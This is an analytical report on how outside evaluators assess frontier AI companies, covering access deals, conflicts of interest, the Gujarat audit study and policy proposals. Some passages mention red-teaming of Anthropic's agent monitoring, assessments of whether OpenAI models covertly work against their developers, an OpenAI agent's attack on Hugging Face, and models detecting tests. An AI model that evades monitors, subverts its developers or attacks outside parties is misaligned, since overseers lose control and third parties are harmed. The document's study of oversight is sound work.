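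His remaining objection is the most serious, because disclosure would do little to address it. An evaluator that hopes to be invited back has a reason to be gentle, even if the company makes no threats. The protections requested in the letter cover lawsuits and loss of funding, but a company can just let an agreement expire.

METR's experience, however, is some evidence that an evaluator can criticize a company without losing access. In May it called Anthropic's evidence on automated research inadequate, and by October it had deeper access than any other evaluator there. But this is one case, and Anthropic was under heavy public pressure to admit outsiders at the time. A company could also drop a small firm more easily than METR, which is well known enough that people would notice its absence.

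*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests rotating evaluators, which reduces familiarity and the risk that a company captures them. Evaluators who know their turn will end also have less to lose by being blunt. However, newcomers have to learn each company's systems from scratch. Even METR, which had reviewed Anthropic several times before starting its eleven weeks there, relied heavily on two of the company's researchers to interpret the data.

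### What the companies had signed by December

The negotiations were difficult. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic then became more flexible and announced its terms in October. OpenAI signed its agreements on 16 November.

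| Company and evaluator | Work | Status | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Risks, incidents and company practices | Six METR employees have access | No approval needed; narrow redactions |
| Anthropic and SecureBio | Chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | Under way | Anthropic must approve |
| Anthropic and Faculty (owned by Accenture) | Model tests, attacks on safeguards, alignment | Early stage | More limited than METR's |
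| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Signed; six people for four months | Two reports, with redactions |
| OpenAI and METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Signed; a second assessment, of monitoring, awaits agreement on scope | With redactions |
| OpenAI and Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Signed; six weeks, with a longer follow-up intended for early 2027 | Nothing on models used only internally |
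| OpenAI and Goodfire | Analysis of models' internal workings during training | Signed | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; some findings public |

Anthropic was also in talks with Hugging Face. Anthropic has sorted its evaluators into three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier conduct narrow investigations and need permission to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without permission, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public. The top tier, which includes METR, adds employee-like access.

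METR's staff have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic has given up the veto it held over METR's reviews earlier in the year. As written, these terms come close to what the Forum's letter asks for.

SecureBio has much weaker rights than METR. It is in the lowest tier, so Anthropic can stop it from publishing. Yet SecureBio is reviewing the subject in which METR has said it lacks expertise, and in which outsiders have the fewest other ways to check Anthropic's judgement. The evaluator with the strongest rights is therefore not the one with the relevant expertise. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after the current review.

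### Narrow access at OpenAI

OpenAI calls the access it gives "deep". ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes a list that includes source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with engineers, depending on what each evaluation needs. Critics say this is well short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages.

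In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but notes that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. OpenAI acknowledges that METR proposed a broader survey of misalignment than the one they agreed on. To Mowshowitz, Goodfire's work seems much like ordinary contract work. In standards terminology, it might even be a first-party assessment, depending on how much control OpenAI has over it. Mowshowitz also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

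Evaluators can find faults even with narrow access. In March, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and discovered several new vulnerabilities. METR reports a similar result from OpenAI in October, where one METR employee and one Redwood Research employee also spent three weeks.

Apollo's access is much less useful for showing that a fault is absent, which some of the claims it will assess require. One such claim is that OpenAI's models have not attempted to subvert their developers during internal use. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* explains that the access covers only agreed claims, particular models and set periods. A clean result would not be evidence about a model outside the agreement, or one that OpenAI's staff started using the following week.

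Apollo has at least secured the right to disclose the limitations of its work, and its two reports will do so, including questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI can remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions.

### Talking to employees, and three dismissals

Interviews matter because they can reveal things a company didn't record. Apollo may speak only to employees whom OpenAI has approved, although it can suggest names. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. It also can't publish what an employee says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

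If an engineer told Apollo that her team had skipped a safety test, Apollo could look for the missing result in the records or ask OpenAI to confirm what she said. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. This protection is useful, but it depends on the engineer speaking up, and the rules require her either to be on an approved list or to accept that her employer will know about the conversation.

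In the autumn OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. CNBC reports that OpenAI said they had broken its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak, and worried that OpenAI would cut corners on safety behind closed doors. OpenAI disputed that characterisation and said it remained committed to embedding outside assessors.

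Both explanations for the dismissals could be true, since an employee can break a rule about confidential information while helping an evaluator. An outsider can't tell whether OpenAI applied its rules fairly without knowing what the three shared and what they were allowed to share. Either way, the effect on other employees may be much the same, because it is safest for them to say very little to an assessor unless the company tells them clearly what they may say.

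All three later criticised the November agreements as a retreat from Altman's promise. Balesni recalled that in his last week at OpenAI, evaluators were still bargaining over small improvements in access that he thought Altman had already promised publicly. In response to the general criticism, OpenAI said that embedded assessments have no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list.

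### The investigation of the Hugging Face attack

The three had also been closely involved in METR's report on the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for the two outside evaluators that investigated it. OpenAI counts the investigation as part of its work with third-party evaluators. As in their other outside reviews, the company under scrutiny worked with investigators it had accepted. METR takes no direct payment from AI companies, so OpenAI presumably did not pay for METR's part.

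Investigators normally rely on a contact inside the company, and this is probably unavoidable because somebody has to find and explain the records. But they can lose their best guide if the company removes that person. A formal agreement could require the company to name a replacement and let the investigators keep talking to the original contact.

In July METR published an outline of the questions outside investigations of such incidents should answer, the access they might need and how investigators should share their findings. It later proposed a broad assessment of alignment at OpenAI and asked to analyse internal incidents, giving the Hugging Face attack as its example, but the agreement it signed covers only one training run. If another OpenAI agent attacked an outside company, METR would probably have to negotiate again before it could investigate.

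### What developers want from outsiders

The disagreement over access partly reflects different ideas of what an outside assessment is for. *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) gives the views of members of the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body. In their view, internal teams assess what a model can do and whether the safeguards are good enough. Outsiders can complement that work "where appropriate", by confirming the developer's results, contributing independent methods or supplying expertise the developer lacks. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) similarly describes outside assessments as a way to confirm safety claims or add evidence for them, and to protect against blind spots.

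In both accounts the assessment begins with the developer's claim, whereas the evaluators ask in their letter for freedom to examine incidents and how the company runs its training, oversight and safeguards. Starting from a claim gives the evaluator something definite to test and makes it easier to see when a conclusion goes too far. OpenAI's later guidance on trustworthy evaluations says that a useful report specifies the claim its test addresses. It also warns that the "harness", the software that gives a model its tools and keeps track of its work, can change the result. The bank in the earlier example needed this information. But a company that chooses the claims can avoid the ones it would find hardest to defend.

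Developers also have good reasons to restrict access. METR disclosed two security incidents from 2026, in which attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and later searched METR's public-facing systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. ITPro has traced AI incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to configuration mistakes by Irregular, a firm that tests AI security. An evaluator with the access of a senior employee gives attackers another way into the company, so it should have to meet the same security requirements as senior employees.

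*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends measures such as company-managed devices, background checks, activity logs and supervised access. It also warns that a company with too much control over the evaluators' notes and records can undermine their independence. A log of the files an evaluator opens helps detect theft, but it could also show the company what the evaluator is investigating weeks before the report is due. One solution would be to have a separate security team read the logs and forbid it to share them with the people under assessment unless it suspects a breach.

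### Where the evaluators' money comes from

Most of the leading evaluators are nonprofits, and METR is probably the best funded of those that rely on donations. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. That would pay for about 37 laboratory trials like the one with novices, if METR could find the people to run them. METR accepts access and free products from companies, but no fees. The access matters more, because METR's work depends on seeing models before the public does.

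Other evaluators take payment. According to a summary of OpenAI's 2025 terms by the marketing firm Stan Ventures, the company compensates assessors with money or subsidised computing, and never makes payment depend on whether the results are favourable. This arrangement meets the Forum's condition on payment, which does not forbid fees, but it leaves open whether a critical assessor gets another contract. Goodfire and Faculty are commercial businesses, so an AI company they assess may also be a customer, an investor or a possible buyer.

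Donations avoid that problem, but Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* argues that philanthropy is too unpredictable to support a large field. It proposes that the leading developers pay into a common fund, so that no single company pays its own assessor. The Frontier Model Forum would start the fund by bringing its founding members together to provide the first money. Unless someone else decided how to spend it, the companies would still be choosing their evaluators as a group.

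## Who chooses and pays the auditor

Nobody appears to have run an experiment on how payment affects AI assessments. The closest evidence comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where economists changed who chose and paid the auditors at about half of 473 industrial plants. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that auditors reported far more honestly under the new arrangement.

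### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Gujarat requires plants that could pollute heavily to submit a yearly audit. Each plant in the study normally hired and paid a private audit firm, which visited three times, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and reported to the state regulator. The rules looked strict. Audit teams needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify a firm that filed false reports.

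The low price of audits suggested that many auditors were not doing the work. Plants paid an average of about $480 for an audit, while taking and analysing all the samples cost about $800 at a typical textile plant. Auditors and plants both told the researchers that a report could cost as little as $200.

The sample was every eligible plant in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly put 233 plants in the treatment group and left the other 240 under the old system. They made four changes for the treatment group:

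- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900 from a central pool.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half of auditors earned about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter about $700.

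Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise measurements at a sample of the other plants, so the researchers could compare honesty in the two groups.

| | Old system | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings of airborne particles that fell just below the limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | about 5% |

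Under the old system, auditors reported only 7% of particle readings as above the legal limit, but in repeat measurements 59% were above it. The auditors' readings bunched just under the limit and the repeat measurements did not, so auditors were evidently inventing readings low enough to comply but not so low that they looked suspicious.

Some firms audited plants in both the treatment and control groups at the same time. These firms reported readings as within the limit 18 percentage points less often at treatment plants than at control plants, so better firms joining the scheme can't explain the improvement.

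The audits also reduced pollution, but this effect was less clear. About six months after the last audits, average emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the treatment group than at those in the comparison group. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group accounted for part of the difference, which shrank to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings.

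The share of readings within the legal limits barely rose, because most of the reduction in pollution came from the dirtiest plants, which usually stayed above the limit. These plants had the most to lose from an honest report, because the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit.

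### What the bundled design cannot separate

Every plant in the treatment group got all four changes, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from randomly assigning auditors, paying them from a central pool, raising their fee or repeating their measurements. A government that copied only the central pool would be relying on a result for a different policy.

There is also some weaker evidence about the individual parts. Reported pollution at treatment plants jumped when accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses helped, although the researchers had not randomised them separately. Auditors whose readings at an old-system plant had just been checked also became more accurate at such plants, perhaps because they realised they could be checked again.

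Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. Without repeat measurements, an auditor could take the higher fee and still invent the readings. If plants could choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still bring in business. Random assignment would not help much if the fee did not cover the cost of sampling.

Gujarat's old system already had licences, a limit on repeat engagements and a penalty for false reports. These measures were not enough there, though they are common suggestions for AI evaluators.

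### How far the result carries to AI

Pollution has a true level, so someone else can check a reading by putting the same kind of instrument in the same chimney ten days later. Some claims about AI can be checked in the same way. A second laboratory could rerun the 300 English requests, or search the bank's payment records for transfers that nobody approved. Repeating a random selection of tests like these would catch an evaluator who had invented results or left out the bad ones.

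Repeat assessments would not catch a fault in a method that both laboratories use. If the model detected the test both times, for example, a bonus for agreement would reward both assessors for the same mistake. Gujarat's auditors had a sound method but often didn't use it. The biology trial's researchers, by contrast, did careful work and still could not say how far their result applied, a problem that changing who pays an honest assessor would not solve.

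It may be impossible to check a judgement about catastrophe by measuring again. Anthropic called the risk from automated research "very low", for example, and a repeat inspection could not establish whether that was right. A second team could study the same evidence, but it would only produce another judgement.

Random assignment also requires auditors who can replace one another. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year and 34 in the second, all certified for the same work. Few organisations evaluate AI systems, and they specialise, so a random draw might send METR to assess a model's biological weapons risk, which is outside its expertise. Random assignment would not fix short deadlines or withheld records.

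Finally, bias would be harder to detect in AI assessments. In Gujarat, it was visible because hundreds of readings clustered just below a known limit. A handful of AI companies publish a few risk ratings a year, mostly in words, so an equally large bias might leave no visible pattern.

Payment is still relevant. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of credit ratings, which are also partly judgements. It compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

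### What developers and outsiders report about AI

The evidence from AI itself is observational. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) scored 186 reports that developers had published with their models and 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders, on how much detail they gave about seven subjects, including bias, privacy and environmental impact. A score of 0 meant that the source did not cover the subject, and 3 that it gave enough detail for a reader to understand the evaluation. Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outside evaluations 2.64.

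That gap exaggerates the difference between outside and developer evaluations. The researchers found outside studies by searching for evaluations of these subjects, so the data omit outsiders who never looked at privacy but include developers who never mentioned it, with a score of 0. The scores measure detail, not whether the evaluation was sound. The study also compares evaluations by who did them, not by who paid for them.

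Interviews with ten people at model developers give a better idea of motives. One said that developers often run evaluations only if they help sell the product, affect business measures, "or if regulation forces us". Another said that the environment had become a touchy subject, so companies avoided looking bad by reporting nothing. Developers' reporting of environmental costs did fall sharply after the third quarter of 2023. They had published these figures before, so a lack of methods can't be the whole explanation.

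The conflict of interest led to false numbers in Gujarat, but in these interviews it led to missing numbers, which an auditor hired to check a company's published claims would not find. Even an independently paid auditor can't find all the missing information, because only the developer knows some of it, such as whom it employed to label its data and what it paid them.

### Four proposals

Four proposals for AI would change who chooses the assessor, who pays, or what the assessor has to lose.

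| Proposal | Who chooses the assessor | Who pays | What a careless assessor risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed verifiers | The developer, from a licensed list | The developer | Its licence |
| Mandatory insurance | The insurer, which the developer usually chooses | The developer, through premiums | The insurer's own money |
| Common fund | The fund | Developers jointly | Future assignments |
| Government testing | A public body | Taxpayers, or developers through fees | Public and political criticism |

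### Licensed verifiers

Under this proposal, the government sets the level of safety developers must achieve and licenses private organisations to judge whether they have achieved it. These verifiers compete for developers' business and can improve their methods without waiting for a new law. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* traces the idea to Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and the policy writer Dean Ball. Fathom, a nonprofit, turned Ball's version into model legislation.

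In *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argue that a legal requirement would create a profession outside the AI companies, as one did in financial auditing. They point out that the public learned of the summer's hacking incidents only because the companies chose to disclose them.

The AI Frontiers essay objects that developers would typically select and pay the organisations that certify them. European notified bodies have the same weakness. So did Gujarat's old system, in which licensed private auditors competed for the business of the plants they audited.

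Fathom (2026) replies that the FRONTIER Act, the main federal bill of this kind, holds both developers and verifiers to one public standard and lets the government revoke a verifier's licence if its work fails in practice. But Gujarat's regulator could also decertify auditors, and the threat achieved little because hardly anyone checked the auditors' readings. When the risk is a rare catastrophe, a verifier's work might not visibly fail until the catastrophe happens. The reply would be much stronger if the licensing office assigned the verifiers itself and repeated a random sample of their tests.

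Reputation may do more to keep auditors honest in AI than it did in Gujarat, because there would be only a few AI verifiers and the public would watch them closely. Duflo and colleagues accept that concentrated markets give auditors better incentives, but note that those incentives have not kept reporting reliable in the United States without regulators' oversight.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. It went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, where Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Under the bill, a new Commerce Department official would license the verifiers (WLRN, 2026, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*). By 1 December, Trahan was reworking the bill and might proceed without Obernolte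 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The original bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January.

Anthropic has circulated a draft bill under which outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and regularly review each large developer. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes it as an early, private draft. Politico obtained a copy, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) relays that companies could pay the evaluators as long as payment did not depend on the results. AEF-1 has the same rule, which still lets a company switch to a more lenient evaluator the next year.

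Some states have gone further. Connecticut has enacted a pilot under which it may approve up to five verifiers, whose certificates would help a company in court without fully protecting it from liability. Published accounts of California's verification bill, SB 813, conflict. The AI Frontiers essay says the bill failed, but Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) describes it in November as recently signed. The same article says California has also passed AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence.

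### Insurers with their own money at stake

The AI Frontiers essay instead proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance. A developer could still shop around for a lenient insurer, but an insurer that underestimates the danger has to pay for the damage, so it has a reason to hire good assessors and charge careless developers more.

Nuclear power is the usual precedent. Reddy describes how American nuclear insurers sent their own engineers to inspect plants, modeled the risk and recommended improvements. Premiums gave operators a continuing reason to become safer, and the government covered losses too large for the industry.

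Insurers, however, may not know what to charge. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* says that insurers lack data on how often AI causes losses and how large they are. The problem is worst for rare catastrophes. Suppose a disaster would cost $100 billion. The expected loss is $100 million a year if the disaster's yearly probability is 1 in 1,000, but only $1 million if it is 1 in 100,000. Ten years without a disaster would hardly help an insurer choose between these figures, because the chance of that is 99% in the first case and 99.99% in the second.

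The insurer also can't lose more than its capital. A company with $10 billion in capital loses no more in a trillion-dollar disaster than in a $10 billion one, so it has less incentive than the public to prevent the larger disaster.

CSIS proposes a national database of AI incidents to supply some of the missing figures, and a federal backstop for losses too large for private insurers. A database would help with common failures, such as agents that delete files or make unauthorised payments. It would help much less with an engineered pandemic. Insurers would have to price that risk from tests and expert opinion, so they would need the same assessments whose reliability is in doubt. Freedman and Hadfield similarly say that insurers currently have no trusted outside basis for evaluating catastrophic AI risks.

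Trout (2024) proposes a compulsory programme run by the government. Developers would pay a fee for each large training run. Trout recommends basing the fee on effective compute, which is roughly the computing power used, adjusted for more efficient methods. Setting the fee would not require an auditor's opinion, which would remove one conflict of interest. But two developers who used the same effective compute would pay the same fee, even if one was much more careful.

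AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests catastrophe bonds, in which investors put up money in advance and may lose it if a defined disaster occurs. With the money already in place, an insurer's bankruptcy would matter less, but investors would still have to decide what return to demand for a risk with no record of losses.

People who favour insurance sometimes have a stake in it too. LawAI, a legal research institute, published a post on whether insurers will reduce harm or just protect their customers from liability. Its author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells help with insuring AI. According to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026), the company also helps to fund AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes independent AI audits. More audits would presumably be good for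 the company's business.

No leading federal AI bill appears to make insurance compulsory for developers.

### A common fund that assigns assessors

The fund that researchers Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie proposed in Tech Policy Press comes closest to the Gujarat treatment. Each leading company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, roughly $10 million to $50 million. An independent nonprofit, advised by industry and civil society, would run the fund and select and pay the assessors. It would also replace each company's assessor after a set period and give assessors a protected way to report interference.

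This would stop a company from dropping an assessor who wrote a harsh report, but companies could still threaten to leave a voluntary fund. The Gujarat study doesn't show how much influence that threat would give them, because the researchers raised the money for the pool and the plants contributed nothing.

A law could make the contributions compulsory and bar company representatives from helping to choose the assessors. The fund would also need to check the assessors' work, for example by paying a second team to repeat randomly chosen tests, as in Gujarat, and by planting known faults for the assessors to find.

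New auditors need time to learn a company's systems, so the fund could assign a team for two or three years and still decide by itself when to replace it. Duflo and colleagues suggest similarly long assignments for financial auditors.

The fund remained a proposal in December 2026, with no prominent bill behind it.

### Government testing

A public body could also do the testing itself. In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues compare this with leaving the development of tests to contractors, grant-funded groups or AI companies. They find that government institutes are more independent of developers and can better protect secrets and use classified information. These are large advantages in biology, where private evaluators may not have access to the most relevant intelligence. The disadvantages are the expense and the risk that little expertise develops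 outside government.

Governments may also struggle to keep up with the technology or match the companies' salaries. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that they hire outside specialists to develop tests jointly, which would bring in expertise while leaving the final judgement with public officials. A public tester would also need a legal right to enough testing time, since even the UK AI Security Institute got only three working days with Claude Opus 4.6.

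A government also has its own interests. It may want domestic companies to stay ahead of foreign rivals, and its leaders may already have taken a position on AI risk. In September 2026 President Trump called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax". A testing body that answered directly to him might find it hard to report that the risk is real. Fixed terms for its directors and a duty to publish results would offer some protection.

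In November 2026 two Democrats and one Republican in the House published an outline of the SAFE AI Act (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Transformer reports that the act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act would require high-risk systems to be shown safe in government facilities, and fees on AI companies would fund the authority overseeing this. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) notes that Jayapal's proposal is a framework and not an introduced bill.

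Other prominent proposals call for independent testing without settling who should do it. In a letter published by the advocacy group ARI (2026), a coalition that includes Consumer Reports and Common Cause asked the Senate for mandatory, independent audits against standards set by the government. On 30 November, Dario Amodei proposed independent safety testing and giving the government power to block unsafe models, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

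Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, with 56 of the 100 Senate seats. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes it needs to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a presidential veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, which he considers hard without weakening the rules.
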